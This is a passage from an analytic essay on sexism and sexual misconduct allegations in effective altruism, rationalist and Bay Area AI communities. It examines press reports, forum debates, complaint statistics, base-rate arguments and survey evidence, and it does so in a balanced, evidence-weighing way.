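Other critics thought shy men could create a culture as bad for women as the one they had suffered under. *The shy and nerdy persuasion* (2014) argues that a world built around their norms would be worse for women, because so many of them are certain they are fair and can't accept that other people's different reactions are equally valid. Salon's *The plight of the bitter nerd* (2015), by the blogger Arthur Chu, was more sympathetic. Chu had felt much of the same shame, but distinguished fears in a man's head from the groping and harassment that women in technology had experienced.

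Reagle's explanation is that intelligence and odd interests make some people outcasts at school and successful afterwards. They come to think of themselves as unusually objective, and believe they would never exclude anyone because they remember being excluded. One of his examples is the statistician Nate Silver, who had six women on an editorial staff of 19. Silver rejected the suggestion that his newsroom was macho, saying its members were "weird nerds" and outsiders. This explains how men who dislike macho behaviour could still maintain a masculinist culture, but a few famous cases aren't enough to establish how often this happens. Reagle also thinks the word "privilege" provokes defensiveness, and that Aaronson's critics might have done better to ask him how the physicist's victims would feel about seeing the lectures online.

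Aaronson's story was personal, emotional and impossible for readers to check, and Alexander treated it as a good reason for feminists to change how they write. Aaronson compared Alexander's essay to Galileo's *Dialogue* and described it as reason taking a stand. Personal testimony could therefore strongly influence people who admired detachment. Women's testimony on LessWrong had come with a warning, which looks like a double standard, although Daenerys wrote the warning, the two audiences only partly overlapped, and some feminists mocked Aaronson's testimony too.

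The two sides were also closer than the angriest posts suggested. In *How can we fight online shaming campaigns?*, Aaronson reports that he and Penny got on well over coffee and planned to write together, offering advice for shy nerds. A women's reading group at MIT invited him to dinner, and Penny took part.

### Sexism on the EA Forum

In effective altruism, the dispute was more about how members respond to complaints. According to TIME, after Keerthana Gopalakrishnan posted about sexism in November 2022, one commenter called the post bigoted against polyamorous people, and another wrote that it would "pollute the epistemic environment". She took the post down.

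Soon afterwards, a 22-year-old student wrote on the EA Forum that she was sad and scared about the movement she had joined. A friend had told her that some men had ranked the women in Bay Area EA they wanted to sleep with. She wrote that she was "89% certain" that effective altruism had a problem with emotions, and said she had adopted the forum's usual style so that readers would take her seriously. This is direct evidence that the forum's norms affected how she described being hurt.

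The comments also contained the best case for detachment. The student had mentioned another woman's past accusations as an example of harm the community might have ignored. Several people who knew about the case replied that some of the accusations were false, and others said organisers had investigated some of her claims and acted on them. After a private conversation, the student said she understood the matter better. Sympathy alone would not have corrected the record, and could have left innocent people under suspicion. But another reader thought this dispute had overshadowed the rest of the post, and people could judge whether ranking women was acceptable without settling the old accusations.

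In a later post, a man in the movement rejected the defence that effective altruism may be no worse than other communities. He argued that effective altruists would never recommend a charity for being about average, so they shouldn't accept average levels of sexism either. That is a good reason to improve, whether or not the community's own culture causes the sexism.

### Cryonics and the "hostile wife"

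Cryonicists had a similar quarrel with women who were mostly outside their movement. In a 2008 essay, *Is That What Love Is?*, Mike Darwin, Chana de Wolf and Aschwin de Wolf wrote that cryonics had provoked intense hostility from cryonicists' spouses since the 1960s, which they called the "hostile wife phenomenon". A man who believes that freezing might save his life sees his wife's opposition to it much as he would see opposition to an operation.

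Kerry Howley's 2010 *New York Times Magazine* article, *Until Cryonics Do Us Part*, presented the views of one such wife, Peggy Jackson, a hospice social worker who was married to the economist Robin Hanson. She saw people die all the time and asked what was so good about her that she should live forever. The wish seemed selfish to her. Hanson thought that signing up for cryonics could look like buying a one-way ticket to a foreign country. "Hostile" poorly describes these objections, which are about death and loyalty.

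The word "wife" may also be misleading. If three quarters of the cryonicists in mixed-sex marriages are men, and husbands and wives are equally likely to object, there will be three hostile wives for every hostile husband. The real ratio could be higher even if men and women had the same attitudes, because most of the women Romain found at Alcor had followed a man who already accepted cryonics.

### Work, home and polyamory

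Gopalakrishnan noticed that effective altruists in the Bay Area seemed to work together, live together and sleep together. Shared houses save rent in an expensive city and give newcomers friends who care about the same things. But one man may be a woman's housemate, part of her social circle and someone who can recommend her for a grant. If she turns him down or complains about him, she may lose her home, friends and career prospects at once. This can happen in any close community, but it affects women more where men control most of the jobs and money.

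Polyamory means having more than one romantic relationship with the knowledge and consent of everyone involved. Nobody has good figures for how common it is in effective altruism, but a former EA data scientist interviewed by TIME estimated about 30%. Several of the women TIME interviewed thought polyamory encouraged men with influence over careers to recruit younger women into uncomfortable relationships. Gopalakrishnan said men at informal gatherings had tried three times in one year to persuade her to join their group of partners. She said that when she refused, they shamed or pressured her, describing monogamy as jealous and polyamory as more enlightened and rational.

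Defenders of polyamory reply that this criticism blames a consensual way of life for the behaviour of people who ignore consent. Many women choose polyamory enthusiastically, as TIME acknowledges, and monogamous bosses also proposition their staff. If about 30% of members are polyamorous and polyamory makes no difference, they would still be involved in about 30% of incidents. A fair test would compare how often polyamorous and monogamous members behave badly, but nobody has published one.

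Critics have a stronger argument that doesn't require polyamorous men to behave worse than monogamous men. Suppose ten men in a small field can offer work to a young researcher, and seven of them have partners. If all ten are monogamous and faithful, only the three single men might ask her out, but if all ten are polyamorous, any of them might. Even polite invitations could become a burden when most of the people who can help her career are also possible suitors. The remedy would be to keep people who decide on jobs and grants from dating applicants, which leaves everyone free to be polyamorous.

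The pressure Gopalakrishnan described fits the definition of masculinist culture more closely than polyamory itself does. The men treated her reluctance as irrational, although she didn't need to justify refusing. She told TIME that she had grown used to overriding her gut feelings because they weren't rational.

### The shared-house calculation

TIME also reported on a house in San Francisco where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. In late 2021 an ex-girlfriend of one of the house's two leaders accused him of sexual misconduct. The other leader, a woman, said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent. He denied both allegations. In a shared document where the residents discussed what to do, one asked how to live with someone who had an "X% chance" of having done something horrible. Another replied that, depending on the definition, 1–10% of people have committed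 sexual assault, which "implies a probability between 27% and 96%" of living with an offender.

If a share p of people are offenders, and n housemates are like people picked at random, the chance that at least one of them is an offender is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 31 housemates, the lower figure gives 1 − 0.99^31 ≈ 27% and the higher one gives 1 − 0.9^31 ≈ 96%. The arithmetic is correct for a house of about that size.

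But the result would have been the same without an accusation. The residents needed to know how likely it was that this man had done what his ex-girlfriend alleged, so they should have started with the 1–10% for one person and adjusted it for the accusation. In the Bayesian reasoning that rationalists teach, the adjustment depends on how much more likely such an accusation is if the man is guilty than if he is innocent. The multiples below are only illustrative.

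| How much likelier the accusation is if he is guilty | Chance of guilt, starting from 1% | Chance of guilt, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No accusation | 1% | 10% |
| 5 times | 5% | 36% |
| 20 times | 17% | 69% |
| 100 times | 50% | 92% |

Most of the discussion should therefore have been about the accusation. The other leader's account of the bed might raise the multiple. The man replied that the allegations had come months after a messy breakup and that she was using them to control him, which might lower the multiple. The residents could have weighed these points without any numbers.

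The resident may only have meant that nobody in a large house can be sure about everyone they live with. That is true, but it makes a specific accusation look like part of the ordinary risk of having housemates, and any accusation would seem to matter less in a larger house. Critics have good reason to object to how the resident used the calculation, but the mistake was leaving out the evidence, and rationalists should object to that as much as feminists do.

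## Press reports and personal accounts of sexual misconduct

Since late 2022, women in effective altruism, the rationalist community and the wider Bay Area AI industry have publicly accused men there of sexual harassment and assault. Many say that friends, housemates or colleagues protected the men afterwards. Journalists found witnesses and documents that support some accounts. The accused men's ties to the communities vary widely. One steered students towards sought-after jobs, and another had attended a conference about five years earlier.

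### Gopalakrishnan's post and its reception

Gopalakrishnan's *Women and Effective Altruism* appeared in November 2022, while FTX was collapsing. In it she complained of pressure to join polyamorous relationships, which she later also described to TIME, and said she had seen this pressure in both New York and San Francisco. She wrote that some of the men controlled funding for projects. She had stopped socialising with effective altruists a couple of months earlier. She asked for a code of conduct covering group houses and social events, and wanted the police rather than community mediators to handle sexual assaults.

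Gopalakrishnan named no men in the post and described no incident in detail, so nobody could check or answer her account. She said she was describing her own experience, not making an argument.

The two hostile comments that TIME later quoted from the EA Forum discussion of *Women and Effective Altruism* were less dismissive in full. The reader who called the post bigoted also said that it raised legitimate points, and objected to the link it drew between predatory behaviour and polyamory. The reader who worried about the "epistemic environment" disliked the way it mixed observations with policy proposals. Neither denied that the events had happened, but both judged the quality of Gopalakrishnan's post, and she concluded that the forum would listen only to "debate sophisticated victims".

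Other women disagreed about how typical her experience was. One, who had spent several years in the movement, thought such problems affected too many women but considered some of what the post described unusually severe. Another said she had seen nothing like it. A third, using an alternate account, said that men at EA events had dismissed her ideas and explained her own subject to her. The director of EA NYC and CEA's Community Health team both offered help, and the latter encouraged people to report crimes to the police. On LessWrong, where Gopalakrishnan also posted the piece, one reader was tired of people accusing communities without trying to show that those communities were worse than others.

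Gopalakrishnan later described the post as heavily downvoted, but in the forum thread *What happened to the Women and Effective Altruism post*, a reader pointed to an archived copy with a net score of 64 from more than 200 votes. Strong votes count for more, so the number of people on each side is unknown, but the post clearly divided readers. When it disappeared, some people suspected censorship. Gopalakrishnan explained in the thread that she had taken it down herself because the replies felt like a mob and she no longer expected the community to act.

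### TIME's report

In February 2023, TIME published its report on the seven women, based on interviews with more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Many of the women asked to remain anonymous because so few people controlled the jobs they wanted. TIME corroborated their accounts with other people involved, people the women had told soon afterwards, and documents and screenshots from the time.

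These kinds of support differ in strength. A friend who heard the story the same week can confirm that the woman didn't invent it later for a journalist, but didn't see what happened. A screenshot may preserve the man's own words. The San Francisco police confirmed to TIME that the two women who had accused the co-leader of a shared house had each filed a report, but this doesn't prove that the allegations were true.

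The table shows four of the accounts. Some of the information about the men comes from CEA's Community Health team, which replied publicly to the article case by case.

| Allegation | The man's connection to EA | Further evidence or reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sonia Joseph, then a 22-year-old student, said that over dinner a man nearly twice her age praised sexual relationships between older men and very young women. She felt he was grooming her. | He was a prominent figure in AI with links to EA. | Her roommate confirmed that Joseph had described the incident. |
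| A woman flown to Britain for a job interview said she had to stay in an influential man's home, where he made a sexual remark to her. | He picked out promising students and steered them towards sought-after jobs. | CEA said that more information would follow. |
| An undergraduate said that a speaker invited her to dinner and quickly suggested she join his polyamorous relationship. | He had held significant roles at two EA-aligned organisations. | CEA said that it didn't know of the case. |
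| Two women accused the male co-leader of the San Francisco house of sexual misconduct. | CEA said he had attended one of its conferences about five years earlier. | He denied both allegations. CEA had decided not to admit him to future events. |

Julia Wise's complaint that some of the accused had merely "attended an event a couple years ago" fits the last case fairly well, but not the second, in which a man's position in the movement gave him power over careers.

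The report also describes how people handled complaints, and some of this evidence doesn't depend on whether the allegations were true. An effective altruist in the San Francisco house suggested a mediator, who was a product manager in technology. According to the house's female co-leader, the mediator told the women that the worst outcome would be the end of the man's career, and that they should never go to the police. The mediator said TIME's sources had misrepresented her words. She said that she believed all the women, and that she often advises against involving the police because doing so can retraumatise people. Only the man was accused and only he resigned, but the mediator had recommended that both leaders step down because others had told her that the female co-leader was using the allegations to take power.

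In another case, the same mediator was in a relationship with the accused man while she considered what he should do about the complaint. She recommended a coach to teach him about consent. She told TIME that she had spoken to both sides but didn't regard this as an official mediation. Official or not, she couldn't be neutral about a complaint against her own partner. CEA said it had never referred anyone to her.

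Wise had described her approach in August 2022. She weighed the harm to an accused man if the accusation was wrong against the harm to others if it was right, and preferred to restrict people as privately as possible. Privately keeping a man out of conferences does little damage to his reputation if he is innocent, but it doesn't warn a woman who meets him at a party or is about to move into his house.

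### Bloomberg's report

Bloomberg's March 2023 investigation focused on Bay Area rationalists and AI-safety researchers. It drew on interviews with eight women, five of whom said that men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. Gopalakrishnan and Joseph appear in both reports, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

One woman told Bloomberg that a prominent AI researcher had sexually abused her. She said that after she confronted him, employers withdrew job offers, organisers cancelled her talks, and people told her that such allegations held back AI safety. She spoke anonymously for fear of reprisals.

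The best-documented case concerned the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on rationalist techniques. In 2018, two people accused a man who volunteered and worked for CFAR of abusing them during relationships with him. Both had been 19, and he was about twice their age. They said he had used drugs and emotional manipulation to push them far beyond what they were comfortable with. A CFAR committee responded by circulating a summary of its investigation into earlier complaints. The investigation had largely cleared him, and the summary called him "aligned with CFAR's goals and strategy". After an outcry, CFAR apologised for its response, disbanded the committee and banned him from its events. He didn't respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. The summary is unusually good evidence because it records what an organisation thought at the time and doesn't rely on anyone's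 memory.

A Bay Area rationalist complained that Bloomberg left out the dates of most incidents and so made old misconduct seem current. The man in the CFAR case, for instance, was by then banned from this rationalist's group house, according to the complaint. Without dates, readers can't tell whether a community has improved. Another reader replied that women whose friends had supported them could safely let a journalist identify their case, while women who had faced retaliation could not. If so, the cases readers can identify make the community's response look better than it was. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a woman whose complaint was handled well has less reason to speak to a journalist.

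### A first-person account of the AI scene

Later in 2023, one of the women who had spoken to TIME published *Why I Spoke to TIME Magazine* on the EA Forum under the pseudonym Lucretia. She writes that as a student she met an AI-safety researcher who was active in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Silicon Valley. By her account, he collected manuals by pickup artists, some of which teach men to ignore a refusal, and practised their methods on female colleagues. She says that he abused her and used EA conferences and their afterparties to find followers and targets.

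Lucretia writes that when she later warned the residents of a large "hacker house" he ran, a shared home for people in technology, he told influential AI researchers that she was vindictive and mentally unwell. He also paid a self-described "EA coach", who investigated and declared him innocent. Lucretia doesn't name the man, so his side is known only from her description. She quotes the manuals at length, but the quotations show only what the books recommend, not what he did. Whoever is telling the truth, the coach had a conflict of interest, because the man could stop paying an investigator who found against him.

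Some alignment researchers wrote their own analysis of her case. According to Lucretia, they speculated that she was exaggerating and called the man's alleged history of harassment a set of "correlated weak events". The analysts needed to establish why the reports were correlated. Three women who independently describe similar behaviour by one man provide much stronger evidence than three people repeating the same rumour, because the most likely reason the women's accounts agree is that he behaves that way.

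Lucretia isn't sure her experience is representative of effective altruism or AI safety. She says that she has nothing against the movement or responsible polyamory, and didn't control what TIME wrote or whom it named. She left AI safety for years because she had come to associate controlling an AI with the way this man controlled women. She has since returned to the field in another city, where she finds harassment far less common.

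### New reports in 2026

Recent reporting has shifted towards the wider AI industry. In September 2026, the *New York Times* published an investigation into group homes where AI developers live, work and hold parties. According to Tech Times UK's *Woman Climbed Gate to Escape Notorious AI Hacker House* (2026), one woman reportedly climbed a gate to get out of AGI House in Hillsborough, California, after a resident had repeatedly pressured her for sex.

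Tech Times UK's *Female Tech Workers Warn Each Other* (2026) reports that police had logged 37 incidents at AGI House since 2022, though these were not necessarily sexual offences. The founder Yehong Zhu said that in December 2021 she had reported a former member of an earlier house, Genesis, to the police for rape and assault. She said that the man had fled, that the police had not found him, and that one of the organisers had discouraged her from contacting the police. These houses are part of the AI start-up and investor scene, and nothing in the reports connects them to effective altruism or AI-safety organisations.

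The *New York Post* then reported that women in Silicon Valley were privately sharing a spreadsheet of accusations, some against well-known investors, but it could not verify the individual accounts. The size of the list is also uncertain. Tech Times UK writes of more than 100 men and quotes a source who mentions "hundreds of cases", while *Private List Warns Woman of "Over a Hundred" Allegedly Predatory Men* (Landymore, 2026) refers to hundreds of men. Such a list may help a woman decide whom to avoid, but it is weaker evidence than the accounts in TIME because readers don't know who made each entry, and the men may not know they are on it.

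Three women who work in AI safety and effective altruism have started a more careful collection of accounts of harassment and discrimination, which they gather in confidential calls (Lorenz 2026, *Discrimination in AI safety*). Each person must identify themselves to at least one of the organisers. The organisers accept second-hand accounts only from people who witnessed the incident or have evidence of it. They want funders, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), to require minimum standards from the groups they support. One organiser, Sarah Gokhale, left CEA over its handling of a complaint by Lorenz, and says she now sees harassment and discrimination in AI safety every week. The project could show which procedures fail and how, but it could not show how often they fail.

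### Why the women blame the community

The women who spoke to TIME thought effective altruism itself was partly responsible. They pointed to its male majority, the small number of people who controlled jobs and money, the mixing of work and private life, and members' belief that they were saving the world.

Lucretia gives the most detailed explanation of how a male majority might matter. She uses the philosophical idea of epistemic injustice, which includes the harm people suffer when those around them have no words for what is happening to them. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, for example, a woman could feel wronged at work and be unable to say how. Lucretia had spent most of her life among men, and she believes that closer female friends would have recognised the abuse much sooner, whereas the man's male colleagues admired and copied him. However, women don't always side with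 other women. The mediator in TIME's report was a woman, and the two women in the San Francisco case thought she was protecting the man.

Concentrated power over careers explains why women stay silent about sexual misconduct better than it explains why the misconduct happens. A woman who expects to apply to the same few funders for years has a strong reason not to accuse someone they trust. Men may also respond to the risk of accusations in ways that hurt women. In the comments on *Women and Effective Altruism*, one person claimed to have seen men in charge of hiring turn down talented women to avoid trouble.

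Another commenter pointed out that rules against conflicts of interest could have a similar effect. In a community of 70 men and 30 women with 15 opposite-sex couples, half the women but only 21% of the men have a partner inside the community. A rule that denied people jobs or grants because of their partner's position would affect women more than twice as often. The commenter proposed letting the couple's colleagues make the decision instead.

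When people mix work with private life, there may be nobody with the authority to deal with a complaint. An employer can move two people to different teams, but housemates have no such procedure, which is one reason Lucretia advises women to prefer companies with a human resources department. These departments can also fail. Astrix (2026), in *Reflecting On a Few Very, Very Strange Years*, an essay on sexual violence in Silicon Valley and its subcultures, recalls the engineer Susan Fowler's 2017 account of Uber, in which managers told her that they wouldn't discipline the man who had harassed her, because he was a "High Performer".

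These three explanations fit the AI start-up houses as well as they fit effective altruism. One woman told the *New York Post* that if she tried to get justice and lost, every investor in town would blacklist her. Such accounts support the women's view that these conditions are dangerous, but they are also a reason to ask, as Wise did, whether the problem is specific to the community. Much of the abuse that women described to TIME happened in the Bay Area, and some in three other states and abroad. Journalists looked for misconduct in these particular communities, so their cases can't show whether equally male and close-knit groups elsewhere have less of it.

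Belief in a mission is more specific to effective altruism and AI safety. Joseph told TIME that members thought they were better than other people because they were more rational, and called the result "misogyny encoded into math". People can use expected-value reasoning to excuse almost anyone. If a researcher's work lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, it saves on average eight of the roughly eight billion people alive, which could seem to outweigh one woman's complaint. But the calculation leaves out the women he may harm next, the researchers who leave the field because of him, and the likelihood that someone else could do his job. It also relies on a figure that nobody can check and that his friends have reason to exaggerate.

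Nobody in these reports is known to have made that calculation, but some apparently reasoned similarly. The CFAR committee counted a man's agreement with its goals in his favour, and a woman who alleged abuse was told that her complaint was bad for AI safety. These cases show that the mission sometimes influenced how people responded to accusations, but not that it made misconduct more common. Fowler's account suggests that managers at an ordinary company may also protect a valuable man for the sake of the business.

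## How common misconduct is, and compared with what

Nobody has reliably measured whether sexual misconduct is more common in effective altruism, the rationalist community or AI safety than elsewhere. Defenders are right that the 2023 press reports don't establish a high rate, but their own figures don't show that it is normal. The complaints CEA receives are consistent with anywhere from a handful to hundreds of sexual incidents a year, and surveys of other groups give very different rates depending on what the researchers asked.

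### The argument from base rates

The women who spoke to TIME thought misconduct was a particularly acute problem in effective altruism. The main rebuttal is that any community of this size will produce some terrible accounts. If it has 2,000 women, each with a 1% chance of experiencing serious misconduct in a given year, there would be about 20 incidents a year and 100 in five years. That is enough for several articles like TIME's, whether or not 1% is lower than the rate in other communities.

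Scott Alexander had already made this argument about the technology industry in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Results* (2018). He wrote that every industry has enough harassment to produce horror stories, but journalists may prefer stories about well-off people. Lurid news stories similarly make crime by immigrants seem common, he argued, although immigrants commit fewer crimes than native-born citizens. Publicity may also encourage women in technology to come forward while women in other fields stay silent.

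The fullest discussion of the question for effective altruism is *EA sexual harassment* (2026), a post on the EA Forum. Its author thought the available figures were consistent with effective altruists treating women badly and suppressing complaints, treating women about as well as other communities do, or treating them better than most and discussing failures more openly. The author was unconvinced that the movement was unusually bad, and would have guessed that another community with the same figures was better than most.

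The argument is a valid objection to inferring a high rate of misconduct from seven accounts, but it gives no reason to infer a low rate. A community with five times as many incidents could also produce seven accounts in a magazine.

### What surveys count as harassment

Surveys have found that from 12% to 85% of women have experienced sexual harassment at work. Alexander attributes most of this variation to how the question is worded. Researchers who ask "Have you ever been harassed?" get figures near the bottom of the range, while those who list specific behaviours get figures nearer the top.

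National surveys also differ in what they measure. The UK government (2021) asked about a list of behaviours, the most common being unwelcome sexual jokes, staring and sexual comments. The Pew Research Center and Tulane University (2024) surveyed Americans about harassment in general, while CIO Dive reports a survey about harassment at work, with separate figures for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

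| Source | Who | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | Men and women | At least one listed behaviour in the past 12 months | 43% |
| UK government | Men and women | At least one listed behaviour in their lifetime | 72% |
| Tulane University | Women | Harassment in a public space | 73% |
| Pew Research Center | Women | Unwanted sexual advances or harassment, in or outside work | 59% |
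| CIO Dive | Women in STEM jobs | Sexual harassment at work | 22% |
| Slate Star Codex | Female readers | Sexual harassment or assault at work, by their own definition | 21% |

The National Academies' *Sexual Harassment of Women* (2018), a report on American academic science, engineering and medicine, defines sexual harassment more broadly than most people would. Its definition covers unwanted sexual attention, sexual coercion (such as making a job depend on sex) and gender harassment, which need not involve any sexual interest. Telling a woman she isn't clever enough for science, for example, is gender harassment. A survey using this definition would count many remarks that nobody would report to CEA, so it would find a much higher rate than CEA's records show, even if women had identical experiences in both places.

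### Whether male-dominated fields are worse

Before analysing the 2018 survey of his blog's readers, which had 8,077 respondents, Alexander registered a prediction that women would face more harassment in fields where men outnumber them. Instead, 12% of the 212 women in STEM and other traditionally male fields reported sexual harassment or assault at work, compared with 25% of the 161 women in other fields. The difference is statistically significant.

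The result may still be due to who reads the blog. Alexander acknowledged that his earlier posts, which argued that technology was not a uniquely bad industry, could have attracted readers with unusual experiences or opinions. People in different fields may also differ in what they call harassment. Across fields, harassment at work was closely correlated with harassment outside work (0.81), which suggests that the differences come more from the people than from workplace culture.

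Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Survey Harassment Rates* (2018) quotes a reader who reanalysed the data and found a correlation of only 0.01 between the share of women in a field who reported harassment and the share of men who admitted to it. Alexander had also been reassured by an apparent match between the two.

Other research conflicts with Alexander's survey. The survey that CIO Dive reports found that women in STEM and non-STEM jobs experienced harassment at similar rates. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed federal data and earlier studies and found that women in male-dominated workplaces were more likely to report harassment. Both findings can be true, because some STEM workplaces, such as biology laboratories, may have as many women as men. The findings mean that nobody can estimate the harassment rate in effective altruism from its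 gender composition.

In a later comment on the EA Forum, Alexander used his survey to compare effective altruists with other readers. Among women, 18% of effective altruists reported sexual harassment at work and 57% reported it elsewhere, compared with 20% and 61% of other readers. Only 99 of the women were effective altruists, so their true rate of harassment at work could plausibly be anywhere from 11 percentage points lower than other women's to seven points higher.

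Among women in California, effective altruists were more likely than others to have experienced harassment, on several measures. They were also younger and more often bisexual or polyamorous. The gap remained after Alexander adjusted for sexuality and polyamory, but he didn't adjust for age. The samples were very small, and he doubted anyone could conclude much from the results either way.

The main problem was that the questions covered a woman's whole life, so a 30-year-old who joined the movement last year would mostly have been describing experiences elsewhere. A larger sample would not have solved this. A low rate could mean that women who have experienced less harassment are more likely to join.

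### What CEA's complaint counts contain

Julia Wise told TIME that she had received roughly 20 complaints a year over seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. In *Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community*, Wise (2022) had described the cases from one year, about 2021. She gave the total as 19, though her list has 20 entries.

Only three entries are clearly sexual. One person reported an assault, another reported unwanted touching, and a third felt uncomfortable about past romantic or sexual interactions with someone who now worked at an EA organisation. Other entries concern a person who seemed to exaggerate their accomplishments, a grant that might harm the movement's reputation, and a request for help against people outside effective altruism. Several entries are too vague to classify. Wise left out most people's sex to protect their privacy,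 so readers can't tell how many complaints came from women.

The list also covers complaints made that year, whenever the incident happened. The assault, for example, had taken place years earlier. A sudden rise in complaints could therefore mean that women had begun to trust the team with old cases.

Wise thought effective altruism was "not that different" from other communities, as far as she could tell. She had heard from people who found it better than the communities they knew and from others who found it worse.

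### Dividing complaints by people

Turning complaints into a rate takes several assumptions. If C is the number of complaints, s the share that concern sexual misconduct, r the share of incidents that people report and N the number of people who could be affected, then

incidents per person = C × s / (r × N).

TIME reported that more than 6,000 people attended EA Global conferences in 2022. *Racial and gender demographics at EA Global in 2022* reports that 33% of registered attendees were women or non-binary, which implies about 2,000 people. The table first uses 20 complaints of every kind, then only the three clearly sexual cases from Wise's list.

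| Complaints | People | Share of incidents reported | Incidents per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6,000 | All | 0.33 |
| 20 | 2,000 | All | 1 |
| 20 | 2,000 | One in ten | 10 |
| 3 | 6,000 | All | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2,000 | All | 0.15 |
| 3 | 2,000 | One in ten | 1.5 |

The results range from 0.05 to 10, a 200-fold difference. A defender could cite the lowest and a critic the highest, and both numbers would be derived from CEA's own figures.

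Neither number is a real estimate. The figure of 6,000 probably counts a person three times if they went to three conferences, and it leaves out members who went to none. Complaints may come from parties, workplaces or shared houses as well as conferences. One woman may experience several incidents, so 10 incidents per 100 women doesn't mean that 10% of women experienced one. The reporting rate of one in ten is only an assumption, and people probably report assaults and clumsy flirting at very different rates.

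### The comparison with universities

*EA sexual harassment* compares complaints in effective altruism with complaints at universities, which is fairer than comparing them with survey results. Its author judged that three to six of Wise's cases clearly involved sexual misconduct and estimated that the movement had 4,700 to 10,000 members, which gives an annual rate of 0.03–0.13%. At Harvard, Stanford and MIT, the annual rate is 0.6–2% for disclosures under Title IX, the US law against sex discrimination in education, and 0.09–0.17% for formal investigations.

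The post drew dozens of replies, many of them about what the EA figure leaves out. A woman with a complaint about a colleague would probably go to her manager or human resources department instead of CEA. One commenter therefore suggested multiplying the figure by 100. Another pointed out that this would imply thousands of incidents among a few thousand people, and the first withdrew the number. The post's author could see a case for multiplying by five.

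Effective altruism also has a smaller share of women (26–33%) than a university does. If half of a university's members are women, dividing by all members instead of by women understates the rate for women in effective altruism by a factor of up to 1.9 relative to the university's. Multiplying the post's range by five and by 1.9 gives about 0.3–1.2%, which overlaps with the universities' disclosure rates. Effective altruism's apparently lower rate therefore depends on assumptions that even the post's author might relax.

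A student may also live on campus for most of the year, while many effective altruists see one another at a monthly meetup and a weekend conference. If most members spend much less time together than students do, similar annual rates would mean more misconduct per hour in effective altruism. The comparison would be fairer for members who live and work together.

One commenter on the post had experienced unwelcome flirting at more than half of about ten EA conferences, but at none of about 20 other professional conferences. They reported none of it, partly because each incident seemed minor and partly because they weren't sure what was acceptable in a community that was both social and professional. A woman replied that she had had much better experiences in male-dominated EA settings than in other male-dominated ones. Two accounts are too few to establish whether such behavior is more common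 in EA, but the first shows why a low number of complaints may not mean that it is rare.

A high number of reports can be just as misleading as a low one. Durham University rose to the top or near the top of British universities for reported sexual assaults after it made reporting easier. Suppose one community has 100 incidents and people report 10% of them, while another has 50 and people report 60%. The second would receive three times as many reports despite having half as many incidents.

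### Surveys of women's experiences

In the 2024 EA Survey, men were slightly more satisfied with the effective altruism community than other respondents, with average ratings of 7.24 and 6.88 out of 10. The gap was almost the same in 2022. Women and non-binary people at EA Global also found the events slightly less welcoming than men did, giving an average rating of 4.46 out of 5, compared with 4.56 from men.

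Averages like these can't show how common misconduct is. If 5% of women had experiences bad enough to lower their satisfaction by four points, the average for women would drop by only 0.2 points. Women may also be less satisfied for other reasons, such as the movement's growing emphasis on AI.

In Rethink Priorities' *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, based on a survey from the winter of 2023–24, 19% of people who gave a reason for their dissatisfaction named diversity and inclusion as a very important one and 18% named scandals, compared with 22% for disagreements over causes and 20% for leadership. But "scandals" would include the collapse of FTX as well as sexual misconduct.

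CEA has studied the subject more directly. Low, Oak and Grabowski (2023), in *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women*, announced a project to combine EA Survey data, conference feedback and complaints to the Community Health team. Low wrote that they were open to finding that things were really bad or, on the whole, not all that bad. The project later included about 40 interviews, according to *EA sexual harassment*. The team later said that it had written a long internal document and shared recommendations with EA organisations, but that bureaucratic reasons had prevented it from posting a public version. As of May 2026, *EA sexual harassment* had still found no published results.

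For the wider AI field, *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) analysed 796 complete responses from people working in AI at universities and companies. Men described their workplaces more favourably than women did. About 61% of women and people of other minority genders said they had experienced microaggressions (subtle slights and discrimination), compared with at most 30% of men.

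These figures aren't a base rate for sexual misconduct either. The researchers recruited largely through groups for underrepresented people, and women were 60.6% of the respondents but about 22% of the field. The four questions on misconduct were about how employers deal with it, not whether respondents had experienced it. Respondents rated their freedom to report misconduct without fear of retaliation relatively poorly, so reluctance to complain is not unique to effective altruism.

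A better comparison is feasible. The American Economic Association (2019) surveyed its current and former members about the profession's climate and compared some of the results with similar surveys by other associations. The EA Survey could make a similar comparison if it copied questions from a large existing survey and asked only about the past year and EA settings. If 10% of women in the comparison group had experienced harassment, a sample of just over 300 women would have an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 15% in effective altruism. About 500 women took the EA Survey in 2024. The sample would still miss people who had left effective altruism, so the organisers would also need to contact former members.

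### Whether the comparison settles the matter

A reliable comparison would help women decide where to work. One commenter on *EA sexual harassment* said that if effective altruism were unusually predatory, he or she should warn women against taking jobs there. If it were safer than the alternatives, such a warning could lead them to more dangerous workplaces. The comparison would also help explain the causes, because a much higher rate of misconduct than in equally male and close-knit groups would suggest that something particular to effective altruism was responsible.

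The comparison matters less for deciding whether to act. An event organiser replied that if 10% of people at typical events experienced harassment, it would be important to know if the figure at one's own events was 40% or 0.2%. But if it were 8%, the organiser would spend the time making the events safer rather than showing that they were no worse than average. The post's author answered that comparisons could show which remedies were likely to work. That is a good reason to collect better data, but an organiser can appoint someone to receive complaints in the meantime.

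Some commenters said the only acceptable amount of harassment was zero. The author replied that the easiest way to achieve that would be to disband the movement. Zero is a reasonable goal, but it is a poor test of an organisation because even a well-run one can employ someone who harasses a colleague.

Many of the critics who replied were more concerned with how organisations respond to misconduct. Several had in mind *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, a woman's account, published earlier in 2026, of how CEA handled her complaint. An organisation can have an average number of incidents and still leave a complainant waiting for months or let friends of the accused investigate. People can check for such failures in a single case, using dates, documents and the organisation's own rules, without knowing how common misconduct is elsewhere.

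## Formal investigations and reforms

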